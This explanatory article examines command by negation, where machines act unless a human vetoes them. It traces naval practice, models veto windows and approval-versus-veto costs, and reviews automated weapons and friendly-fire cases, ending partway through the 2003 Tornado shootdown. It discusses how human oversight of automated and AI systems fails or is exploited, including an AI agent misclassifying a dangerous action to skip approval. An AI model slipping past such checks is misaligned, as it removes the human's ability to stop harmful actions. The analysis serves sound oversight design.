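# Command by negation: machines that act unless a human stops them

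## What is command by negation, and where does it come from?

Under command by negation, a subordinate acts without waiting for permission, and the superior steps in only to forbid or stop the action. Navies developed it for officers at sea, and some call it command by veto. Many weapons and a growing number of civilian machines now work the same way, with a computer in the subordinate's place and a person watching it.

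An invented but ordinary example shows how command by negation works between people. A warship's radar picks up a missile heading for the ship. In the operations room, where the crew brings together radar, sonar and radio reports, the warfare officer is running the fight. She announces that she intends to engage the missile and turn the ship to port. The captain, sitting beside her, has heard her and can see the same display. He says nothing, and she launches the ship's missiles without waiting for him to say yes. If he had noticed something she had missed, such as a friendly aircraft on that bearing, he would have said so and she would have held fire.

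*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, explains naval practice to soldiers. It defines command by veto as authority that a commander delegates within set limits and that the delegate uses in the commander's presence, so that decisions come faster. The article had to supply its own definition because Australian naval manuals often mention command by veto but rarely define it, since officers take it for granted. American and allied publications prefer the term "command by negation" and mean substantially the same thing.

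### From the bridge to the operations room

Naval officers had acted without asking for centuries before this, but only because nobody could reach them. Captain Arthur Phillip had orders to found a colony at Botany Bay, but when he arrived in 1788 he decided that Sydney Cove was the better site and put the colony there. London could not have objected in time. Armed forces now call this style mission command, in which the superior says what to achieve and the subordinate works out how. Command by negation requires a superior who can hear of an action beforehand and still prevent it, which Phillip's superiors could not do.

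Radio offered that ability, but at first it made matters worse. In his lecture *Command*, Goldrick (2020), a retired Australian rear admiral, says that junior commanders with a radio in the First World War assumed their admiral knew something they did not, so they either failed to act or followed orders blindly. Admiral Jellicoe, who led the British fleet at Jutland, protested that his officers should never think the commander-in-chief sees what they see. Under command by negation, officers who hear nothing from above are expected to carry on, but these officers took silence as a reason to wait.

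Until the Second World War, a captain could fight the ship from the bridge, where he could see and hear most of what mattered, and he slept a few metres away. Radar and sonar then produced more information than anyone could combine on a bridge in time to use it. The US Navy created a separate room for this work, the combat information centre, which came into common use during the fighting around the eastern Solomon Islands and later spread to Allied navies. Aircraft and guided weapons left less time for each decision, and an attack could come at any hour. No captain could stay awake and fully informed around the clock for long, so captains began to hand decisions, usually about weapons, to warfare officers, while keeping the right to overrule them.

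Groups of ships later went through a similar change, which Captain P. J. Doerr described in *CWC Revisited*, a U.S. Naval Institute article of April 1986. For decades American forces had put one officer in charge of air defence for the whole group, under the officer in tactical command. Defence against submarines and surface ships had no such officer and fell informally to the flagship carrier. The carrier's captain was busy with flight operations, and junior officers kept track of the threats with little senior guidance. In the late 1970s Captain Stuart Landersman extended the air-defence arrangement to defence against submarines and surface ships.

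The result was the composite warfare commander structure. One composite warfare commander is in charge of the group's defence, with separate commanders under him for air, surface and submarine threats. Each of them directs whichever ships and aircraft suit the task, including ships he is not aboard. *Composite Warfare and The Amphibians* (Gillespie, Lesher and colleagues, 1992) explains that fast jets with anti-ship missiles had forced commanders at sea to make decisions ever more quickly. The three subordinate commanders therefore decide and act without seeking approval, while the composite warfare commander monitors them and can veto what they do. Doerr expected that a war against the Soviet Union would allow tens of minutes for a decision, over a battle space that might cover most of the Norwegian Sea, and he thought no one person could keep detailed control of that. CNA, a research organisation,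 describes the structure as the framework for commanding and controlling naval forces during the Cold War, though given Landersman's dates this can only mean the later years of the Cold War.

Across such distances, the subordinate sends a message instead of speaking to the captain in the next chair. An American subordinate reports what he is about to do and marks the report "UNODIR", for "unless otherwise directed". The superior need not sign or answer it. If no objection comes, the subordinate goes ahead and keeps reporting. The superior therefore has to read the report, understand it and send any objection before the action starts.

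Accounts of when the practice began differ by some forty years, largely because they date different things. The Australian article places it between the Second World War and the 1950s, and refers to a captain delegating to officers in the same ship. Accounts that give the 1980s refer to a group commander delegating to officers in several ships, which required better communications. Doerr's remark that group air defence had already worked through a delegate for decades before 1986 fits between these two accounts. The earlier date has weaker support, because the article cites Goldrick's lecture for it and the lecture never mentions command by veto. The sequence of radar, operations room and delegation makes the date plausible, but a manual from the 1940s or 1950s that set out the practice would be much better evidence.

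### What made it work between people

The arrangement depends on who the delegate is. In the Australian account, a trained officer whom the captain trusts, usually the principal warfare officer, carries out a defined set of pre-planned responses. The two share an understanding of the tactical situation and of what the captain wants, so the officer can usually predict the captain's answer without asking. The U.S. Navy's doctrine publication *Naval Command and Control* (1995) cites Admiral Nelson as the model for this. He schooled his captains thoroughly in his intentions before a battle and gave them almost complete freedom once it began.

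Most of the responses are defensive. An incoming missile can cover miles during a few extra seconds of thought, whereas an attack can usually wait for the captain. Gillespie and colleagues saw the same defensive emphasis in the titles of the three subordinate commanders, each of whom is "anti" something, although the recent addition of a commander for air strikes had begun to make the pattern less clear. They objected to running amphibious landings by negation. The Australian navy does not use command by negation for the Tomahawk cruise missile, which a ship fires at targets on land. A higher headquarters plans and approves the strike, and the captain never delegates the decision to use the weapon to a warfare officer.

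The captain also has to be in the room or on the circuit, and decides how much authority to hand over. Navies used to tie this to the ship's state of readiness, from cruising watches up to action stations. Today it varies with the threat, the distance of the enemy and whether the captain is in the operations room. The officer must announce some actions before taking them. She may take others at once and report them immediately afterwards, for example when giving an authorised reply to a radio challenge from a foreign warship. She may always use force in self-defence and tell the captain later.

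The captain remains accountable throughout. The U.S. Navy holds that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility or accountability, so the captain has a strong reason to keep listening.

Officers disagree about how much freedom the subordinate has. Higgins (1996), in *Future Warfare and the Viability of Command by Negation*, treats the practice as the naval equivalent of *Auftragstaktik*, the German army's tradition of giving subordinates a task and leaving the method to them. He expected command by negation to disappear from the direction of whole campaigns, because commanders with better communications and more expensive, politically sensitive forces would want to control more themselves. It has lasted at least aboard ship, where current Australian doctrine still prescribes it.

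In *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, Schaub (2017), a US Army major writing at the Naval War College, rejects the comparison. He argues that command by negation has an underlying requirement to seek approval, which erodes trust and initiative, and that it relies on constant communication over vulnerable networks. He overstates the need for approval. American doctrine tells the subordinate to act without delay and keep the superior informed, and Doerr had already rejected the claim that "command by exception", his term for it, stifles initiative. A subordinate who expects to be overruled may still act as though he needed permission, so Schaub has a point about habits. He is also right about communications, because if the link fails, the subordinate can still act but the superior can no longer veto, as in ordinary delegation.

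### How the idea passed to machines

Engineers arrived at a similar arrangement under another name, partly with naval funding. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal and the limits, a computer carries out the task using its own sensors and motors, and the person watches and intervenes when necessary. According to a report on one such arm by the US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center, the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's research on supervisory control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The work appeared at about the time Landersman was reorganising the defence of carrier groups. The timing and shared naval funding suggest a connection, but they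 do not show that either side borrowed from the other. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, came to call the machine version management by exception, which is very close to Doerr's phrase.

Much later, *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* clearly applies the naval term to a machine, the Aegis combat system in Australia's Hobart-class destroyers. A person sets in advance the conditions under which Aegis will fire a missile or recommend firing one. In one mode, the system responds as programmed unless someone watching intervenes. In the other, a person must physically act at certain points before the missile can leave the ship.

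The article applies command by veto to both modes, which stretches the term. In the second mode, the machine waits for the operator's approval. The label still makes some sense there, since the operator is also a delegate, and the captain listens and can veto the operator's decision. Any claim that a weapon works "by veto" should therefore specify whose action can be vetoed. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1* takes the analogy with human subordinates further and urges Navy leaders to embrace mission command for unmanned aircraft, ships and submarines.

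The analogy between a machine and an officer holds in some respects. A machine is good at pre-planned responses. It can apply the same settings at any hour, and it does so fastest in the defensive emergencies that first led captains to delegate. The captain can widen or narrow its authority as the threat changes, much as with an officer. Testing is a rough counterpart to training, though a test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include.

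Shared intent is harder to achieve with a machine. A warfare officer knows why the captain wants a certain kind of contact engaged, and she may hesitate over one that fits the rules but looks wrong. A system that fires on speed, height and heading applies its settings even to cases the captain would have excluded but did not foresee. Software that takes instructions in ordinary language can represent more of the purpose behind an order than a list of parameters can, but the captain has not spent months working beside it and so has less evidence for predicting what it will do.

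The captain's presence is also less of a safeguard when a machine is acting. Officers work at human speed. One takes a second or two to announce an action, and the captain has usually been following the same events for some time, so the captain can object with little or no added delay. A machine's designers have to build in that chance to object, and there may be little time for it in the emergencies that justify automatic fire.

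When a machine replaces the officer, the commander can remain formally accountable, since a missile system can't be held accountable. But in the naval arrangement, both the officer and the commander have a personal reason to be careful, and using a machine instead removes the officer from the decision to act.

### The terms, and a scale for them

The supervisor is the person who watches the machine and can stop it. A stop before the action begins is a veto, and a stop while it is under way is an abort, as when an operator destroys a missile in flight. The veto window runs from the moment the supervisor can know of an intended action to the last moment a stop still works. Under active approval, the machine proposes an action and does nothing until a human approves it, so there is no veto window to miss.

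Military writers often sort the same arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act before the machine can complete its task, while a human on the loop can step in, but the machine will finish without help. The Royal Australian Navy's 2020 strategy for robotics and artificial intelligence, which the Australian article quotes, makes this distinction and specifies that the person on the loop may stop or modify the outcome before the task is complete. A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop the action.

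The ten-level scale of automation associated with Sheridan and Verplank makes finer distinctions, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. The right-hand column below adds the terms just defined.

| Level | What the computer does | Where that leaves the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2–4 | Offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one | In the loop: chooses and acts |
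| 5 | Acts if the human approves | In the loop: active approval |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop: veto |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | On the loop if an abort is still possible, otherwise out of it |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked (8) or only if it decides to (9) | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Out of the loop |

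Level 6 is the plainest form of command by negation. Its human equivalent is the warfare officer who announces an intention and then acts on it. Naval practice also extends to level 7, as when an officer answers a radio challenge and then tells the captain. This is tolerable because the captain has authorised the reply in advance and can correct the next one. But a supervisor who learns of a missile launch after the event can no longer veto it, and can abort it only if the weapon accepts an abort command and has not yet arrived. The supervisor may still be able to prevent a second launch.

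People use "on the loop" both for supervisors who can prevent an action and for those who can only cut it short. Level 6 also covers different systems, because the scale does not specify how long the limited time is. A system that gives its supervisor thirty seconds and one that gives half a second are both at Level 6, but only the first leaves time to read the display and think about it.

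## How does acting unless stopped differ from waiting for approval?

A warship's radar picks up a low, fast contact heading straight for the ship. The combat system builds a track, compares the contact's speed, height and heading with settings the captain chose earlier, and classes it as a hostile missile. It then selects an interceptor and shows the operator the planned launch. These steps are the same under both arrangements. Under active approval, the system then waits for the operator to approve the launch, while under command by negation it starts a countdown and launches at the end unless the operator stops it.

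Approval and negation systems both launch the ship's interceptor if the operator says yes and hold fire if she says no. They differ only when she doesn't answer in time. The approval system then holds fire and the negation system launches, whether she has checked the contact and is content, or is still reading the display, busy with another contact or out of the room.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled a single weapon under both arrangements and found that the same equations describe both. The only difference they could identify was whether the operator must act to carry out her choice or can stay passive. But they left time out of the model, so their operator always decides before the deadline. Any practical difference between the arrangements must therefore come from the time limit or from how each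 arrangement affects the operator.

The ten-level scale of automation puts approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, also places them next to each other on a shorter scale for weapons. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that this makes a difference in kind look like a small step. They call an approval requirement a gate, because nothing gets through without the human, and a veto window a switch, because the process runs by itself unless the human diverts it. On their account, a supervisor who watches a launch and deliberately lets it proceed has not caused it, even though she would have stopped a bad one. An operator who approves every launch without looking is still a gate, since nothing would launch without her, but she is not a useful one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*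 (2026) describes approval given as a matter of routine as no oversight at all.

The two arrangements also differ when the human answers late. A late approval may still be useful, because the interceptor can launch with less margin or a payment can go out an hour late. A late objection comes after the machine has begun to act, so it can no longer prevent the action and can at best abort it.

### The veto window and its arithmetic

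A veto works only if the supervisor can detect a problem, understand it, decide to stop the machine and send the stop command, and the machine can then halt, all within the veto window. In 1976 Curry and Gai similarly divided the response to a system failure into detection, identification and corrective action, according to a review of failure-detection research by MITRE, an American research organisation. Separating the response into five steps is useful because different things slow each one. A cluttered display delays detection, an opaque machine delays understanding, and a heavy machine keeps moving after it receives the order to stop.

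People can take far longer to understand a problem than to detect it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how the airspeed sensors froze on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The pilots identified the lost readings eleven seconds after the autopilot disengaged, but they kept misreading the aircraft's behaviour until it crashed into the Atlantic. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Both crews were trained, and both were trying to work out what a complicated machine was doing. A supervisor with a veto has to do the same, although neither crew was exercising one.

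Missile defence gives them much less time. Sea-skimming missiles fly 2 to 5 metres above the water, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), which keeps them below the ship's radar horizon for as long as possible. By the standard formula, a radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 2 metres from about 22 km away. Fandom's *Sea skimming*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia page, gives 28 to 46 km and 25 to 60 seconds of warning, figures that fit only supersonic missiles. If the ship first detects the missile at 20 km, it arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 22 seconds at 900 metres per second.

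The supervisor does not get all of that time. Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, defines a combat system's reaction time as the time from detection to missile launch, and warns that slow reactions and slow interceptors bring the interception so close to the ship that debris can hit it. The table below subtracts some of these delays, using invented but plausible figures. The radar and software take 5 seconds to build a track and display it. The interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must hit the incoming missile at least 3 km from the ship. Allowing for a second shot requires 2 seconds to see whether the first one worked.

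| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 67 s | 22 s |
| Latest launch for one shot | 53 s | 16 s |
| Time left for the human, one shot | 48 s | 11 s |
| Time left for the human, if a second shot must be possible | 41 s | None |

The Air France crew needed about eleven seconds to name the failed instrument. The bottom row follows a progression that the National Research Council describes. As missiles get faster and harder to see, a defence that could shoot, look and shoot again must fire both shots without looking in between, then has time for only one shot, and finally for none.

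The table also shows that the designer can choose when the system fires. Waiting until the last useful moment gives the supervisor the most time to veto the launch, but leaves no time for a second shot. If the system instead fires as soon as it has a track, it keeps the second shot but the supervisor has no time for a veto. A system that waits for approval is also limited by the latest launch time, because approval that arrives later is useless.

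When people have no time to veto a machine's action, they can still control its settings. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct, though someone can adjust the system's sensitivity beforehand. Ousborne recommended something similar for ships in crowded coastal waters, with operators fitting the weapon system to the threat through doctrine set in advance instead of trying to react in real time. A captain who does this still decides what the ship will shoot at, but can't veto a particular shot.

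### A simple model of the choice

Which default is better depends on what goes wrong when nobody answers. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a share *p* of the machine's intended actions are wrong, and the human has a chance *r* of reviewing an action in time. Carrying out a wrong action does harm *W*, and failing to carry out a right one does harm *M*. Assume for now that people review equally well under both arrangements.

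The reviewed actions then produce the same average loss either way, which we can call *L*. The rest, a share of 1 − *r*, follow the default. Under approval none of them happens, so each right one costs *M*. Under negation all of them happen, so each wrong one costs *W*. The expected losses per action are:

Approval: *rL* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*M*

Negation: *rL* + (1 − *r*)*pW*

Subtracting the first line from the second removes *L* and leaves:

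(1 − *r*)[*pW* − (1 − *p*)*M*]

Command by negation is better exactly when *pW* is less than (1 − *p*)*M*, that is, when unreviewed wrong actions do less harm than failing to take right ones.

Suppose *p* = 0.01, *W* = 200 and *r* = 0.3, so one intended action in a hundred is wrong and the human reviews three in ten. If a drone proposes to hit a parked truck that will still be there in an hour, waiting does little harm, and we can say *M* is 1. The difference is 0.7 × (2 − 0.99), so approval is better by about 0.71 per action. If the same machine and operator face a missile on its way to the ship, waiting does much more harm, and we can say *M* is 50. The difference becomes 0.7 × (2 − 49.5), so negation is better by about 33 per action.

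Rearranging the condition gives a break-even error rate of *M*/(*W* + *M*). With *M* = 1, negation is better only if fewer than one action in 201 is wrong. With *M* = 50, it is better as long as fewer than one in five is wrong. The review rate *r* does not appear in this expression, so it doesn't affect which arrangement is better. Reviewing more actions only shrinks the gap between them, which disappears at *r* = 1. A busier or slower supervisor is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer approval.

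This reasoning has a long history in human factors. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an expected-value rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule weighs each one's misses and false alarms by their consequences and by how often failures occur. Douer and Meyer likewise assigned values to correct and incorrect decisions to engage or hold fire. The model here is narrower and covers only what should happen when the human has not answered.

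### Testing the assumptions

In practice the commander seldom knows *p*, partly because it depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Douer and Meyer's formulas can be used to calculate how much the surroundings matter. The most discriminating machine in the range they considered, with the firing threshold they used, identifies about 88 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags about 3 per cent of other contacts. Where one contact in five is a real target, about 13 per cent of the machine's intended engagements are wrong. Where one contact in fifty is a real target, about 65 per cent are wrong, even though the machine and its settings are the same. With *W* = 200 and *M* = 50, negation is the better arrangement in the first case and the worse one in the second.

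Testing helps less than one would hope. Scharre draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack between their parts will eventually fail through interactions nobody foresaw, at a rate nobody can reliably calculate in advance. A low measured *p* therefore describes the test conditions, and is weaker evidence of how the system will behave in a new sea, against a new enemy or with a new version of its software.

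The actions that nobody reviews in time may also be worse than average. Doubtful cases take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline unanswered. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle. A hurried observer might take him for an enemy, but a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. In the model, *p* should therefore be the error rate among unanswered actions. If that rate is 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the value of *M* at which negation becomes the better choice rises from about 2 to about 6.

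Errors can also arrive together. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, because testing had not caught how the software would handle it. Eight pilots would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but these aircraft all ran the same program. Because *p* is an average, it does not show whether errors cluster. A fleet that makes one wrong attack in every hundred, scattered over a year, has the same *p* as a fleet that behaves perfectly on ninety-nine days and gets everything wrong on the hundredth. The second fleet is far more dangerous, because many wrong attacks in one morning could kill friendly troops along a whole front or start a war, and *W* for each attack no longer stays fixed at 200. The supervisor also has the least time per action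 on that day. Clustering is a reason to prefer approval, or at least to limit how many weapons can act before someone looks at the results.

An enemy can make this happen on purpose. Scharre describes sending false data to a weapon's sensors and exploiting its predictable habits to trick it into acting. Either would let the enemy partly set *p*, which would then no longer be a property of the machine alone. The enemy can also influence *r*. Burak Oktenli, writing in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that when a machine acts at its own speed and the human reviews at human speed, supervision becomes a formality that an enemy can plan around. He is right, but an enemy who knows that each shot needs approval can exploit that too, by sending more missiles at once than the operator can respond to. A commander has to judge whether an opponent is better at exploiting a machine that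 acts unless stopped or one that waits for approval.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that people review equally well under both arrangements. ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, rejects both for weapons in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. It argues that approving a machine's choice leads people to trust it and stop looking for contrary evidence, and that a short veto period makes this worse by leaving no time for doubt. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are, but including them in the model can reverse its answer.

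In the parked truck example, with *M* = 1, if a reviewer who looks in time is always right, the average loss per action is 0.69 under approval and 1.40 under negation. Now suppose the operator under approval habitually approves 95 per cent of requests, right or wrong, while the supervisor under negation still stops 30 per cent of the wrong attacks and none of the right ones. The loss under approval rises to 1.95, almost all of it from wrong attacks the operator approved, while the loss under negation stays at 1.40. An attentive veto is then better than careless approval, even where waiting would have done almost no harm. If the supervisor under negation also stops paying attention and catches only 5 per cent of the errors, the loss under negation rises to 1.90, nearly the same as under approval.

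People also disagree about the costs themselves, and arithmetic can't settle how many lives on an airliner to weigh against a warship. When a ship fails to defend itself, its sailors bear most of *M*, whereas *W* may fall on an airliner's passengers. Douer and Meyer note that a system's designers and its operators may value the outcomes differently. Under negation, the designers' values are built into the firing threshold, so they determine what happens whenever the operator doesn't respond.

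### Mixing the two arrangements

Since the answer changes with *M* and *W*, a designer has little reason to give a whole machine one arrangement, and can instead sort its actions into classes and choose a default for each. Navies already do this with people, delegating the authority to fire defensive missiles but not the Tomahawk.

The choice between the two usually depends on whether the action can be undone. If a mistake can be undone, *W* is small, so negation is attractive even for an unreliable machine. In Oktenli's proposal, an autonomous system may gather more sensor data or move to a new position by itself, but it needs a human's explicit authorisation to strike near protected civilian buildings. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a fixed period and aborts if no authorisation has come. This is approval with a deadline rather than a veto countdown, because the system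 does not act if the human doesn't respond.

Software designers apply the same rule to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for their users. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends requiring explicit confirmation for high-impact actions and making irreversible actions reversible wherever possible. For example, the agent can write a draft before sending anything, do a dry run, or move a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it. In the model, making actions reversible lowers *W* without making the machine more accurate. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives another reason to limit approval requests, which is that people review them less well when they come too often or under time pressure. Letting the agent take routine actions unless someone stops it therefore protects the quality of review for the rest.

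*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also favours layering oversight by stakes, and says that approving each action of an agent on a long task is impossible by construction. That claim is too strong, because a designer can make an agent stop at every step. But a person then has to supervise it all day, which defeats the purpose of having the agent.

Missile defence shows that reversibility alone is not a sufficient rule. An interceptor's hit on an airliner can't be undone, so a strict rule would require approval before firing. But a missile's hit on the ship can't be undone either, and with 11 seconds or less to act, waiting for approval would often mean the ship is hit. In that case it is better to keep command by negation and improve *p*, for example by letting the system fire on its own only at contacts that fly lower and faster than any airliner, and only while the threat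 lasts.

Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across them. Oktenli points out that each step of an operation may look permissible (move here, scan that, open this) while the sequence ends in serious damage. A design that asks for approval only at the last irreversible step may bring in the human after earlier steps have already determined the outcome. And if the machine itself decides how to classify each action, it will sometimes misclassify a dangerous one and skip approval. He would therefore put the check in a separate mechanism that the AI cannot influence.

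The boundary can also move while the machine is working. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a mathematical rule that compares the expected future loss under machine control with that under human control, including any loss from switching. The human can take control without the machine's agreement, but handing it back requires both to agree. The rule suits work where conditions change gradually, but its estimates of loss are as uncertain as *p* and *W*.

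### How much harm each kind of stop prevents

Approval and veto both apply before an action starts, but some errors only become visible afterwards, so a machine needs an abort even if it has an excellent veto. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots, in which a separate layer of software checked and interrupted the robots. The checks before an action blocked about 96 per cent of unauthorised actions, and rival designs with such checks did equally well. But when conditions changed after the robot had started, the designs that checked only beforehand detected none of the resulting problems. Monitoring during the action detected 61 per cent of them, and cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 per cent to about 22 per cent. Software did the stopping in these trials, so they did not measure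 how quickly a person would react.

The harm a late stop can prevent depends on how much the weapon can still do. Scharre compares several weapons that could use the same sensor to attack enemy radars, and considers what would happen if the sensor mistook a friendly radar for a hostile one. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If it hits the wrong radar, the crew can decline to fire another missile. The Harpy, a small aircraft that circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds for itself, can also hit only one wrong target, but the operators may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air. A drone that launched several missiles without approval could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. If the drone needed approval for each attack, the operator could see the first error and refuse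 the next request.

In a hypothetical case, an armed drone that fires unless stopped carries eight missiles. It launches one every 10 seconds, and each takes 30 seconds to reach its target. Because of a fault, every target is wrong, but the supervisor notices only when the first missile hits. She needs another 25 seconds to understand the problem and stop the drone. By then, 55 seconds after the first launch, six missiles have left and three have landed. Shutting down the drone keeps the last two on board, so six hit. If she can also abort missiles in flight, she can destroy the three still in the air, and only three hit. If she had recognised the fault and shut the drone down before the first launch, none would have hit. If each launch had needed approval, and the operator had waited to see the result of each shot before approving the next, only one would have hit.

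These figures are for a single drone. If ten drones in the air share the fault and the supervisor has to stop them one at a time, the last few will have fired everything they carry before she stops them.

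## Which weapons work this way, and what happened when they fired in error?

For decades, armed forces have had weapons that fire unless someone stops them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists four that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Aegis links a warship's radar to its missiles. Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles, and the US Army also mounts it on a trailer to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs. Patriot is the Army's main air-defence missile. Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, is an early loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it has a target. Many newer loitering munitions carry a camera so that an operator can watch.

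| Weapon | What people set beforehand | What the operator sees | What a stop does | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, automatic mode | Firing rules based on speed, height and heading | Symbols on a screen | Prevents a launch, or destroys the missile in flight | About 11 to 48 seconds for one shot at the sea-skimming missiles in the earlier example |
| Phalanx on a ship | Automatic or manual mode, and directions in which the gun must not fire | Data from the gun's radar | Silences the gun, but can't recall its rounds | About 3 to 10 seconds |
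| Phalanx on land | The same, plus the area to protect | Tracks of incoming shells and friendly aircraft | The same | Well under half a minute |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Criteria for recognising missiles, and which launchers are ready | Symbols on a screen | Prevents a launch, or aborts the missile in flight | From a few seconds to about a minute |
| Harpy | Search area and types of radar to attack | Nothing after launch | Usually nothing | None after launch |
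| Loitering munition with video | Search area, after which the operator picks the target | Live video | Breaks off the dive | Until the last few seconds, if the radio link lasts |

The operators of most of these weapons never see the target. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. If the software has misread the radar, the icon is wrong too, and the operator needs another source of information to discover the error.

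An Aegis crew can switch its pre-set firing rules on or off as the fight changes. On Australia's destroyers, according to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, captains grant more freedom as the weapons become readier to fire, and that freedom follows the official threat warning only loosely. American air-defence crews have more than one order to stop firing. "Cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in the air carry on to their targets. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight. An officer who says "cease fire" when she needs "hold fire" therefore leaves the missiles already launched on course.

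The Phalanx times in the table assume that the gun's radar picks up a missile 5 km away and that the gun opens fire at 2 km. A missile at 300 metres per second covers those 3 km in 10 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second in just over 3. A sailor can press a button in that time but can hardly reconsider what the target is, so the main decision is whether to leave the gun in automatic mode. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett was sailing near the battleship USS Missouri with its gun in that mode. When an Iraqi missile approached, the Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Jarrett's gun shot at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri.

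Operators on land have slightly more time, since a mortar bomb may spend 20 or 30 seconds in the air, and they have to watch for friendly helicopters crossing the line of fire.

AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" command, which lets an operator break off the dive and send the munition round again if she sees a child walk up to the target. Because the operator also chooses the target, this is active approval with an added option to abort. If the munition dives at 40 metres per second from 400 metres away, she has ten seconds to call it off. Only experience in combat could show how often a soldier under fire notices the child in time.

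### Why defence came first

Defence was the first job given to automatic fire because warning is short and many missiles may arrive at once. Shells and missiles also have nobody aboard, and little else in the sky resembles a ballistic missile high above the atmosphere. A mistaken shot at that height wastes an interceptor, a much smaller loss than the city that a missed missile may destroy.

American engineers took this reasoning furthest in Safeguard, the country's first working defence against ballistic missiles, briefly in service in the 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, once a person gave approval, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that Patriot's automatic mode used firing logic adapted from Safeguard.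 But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and radar clutter, where a machine has many more chances to mistake one thing for another, so the conditions that had justified the logic no longer applied.

Hawley still accepts that people approving every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack. He objects to using a mode built for that attack on an ordinary day. At least 89 armed forces now operate air-defence systems, and the same drift has affected many of them. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automatic features of 28 such systems. They concluded that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively watching it, and were left with a job that was small but impossibly complex.

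### Patriot before 2003

Patriot's semi-automatic mode uses active approval, and its automatic mode uses command by negation. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley complains that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, because it gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement the computer is running.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers directed the batteries' responses in the early days of the air war, and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Stray signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars produced false targets. Crews hung makeshift shrouds on the backs of their radars, programmers changed the software, and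 units switched to a manual mode.

The Army nonetheless came home convinced that automatic mode worked. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that research on people and automation pointed to trouble, but it had no effect. Over the following years the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

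### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, within the rules they had been given.

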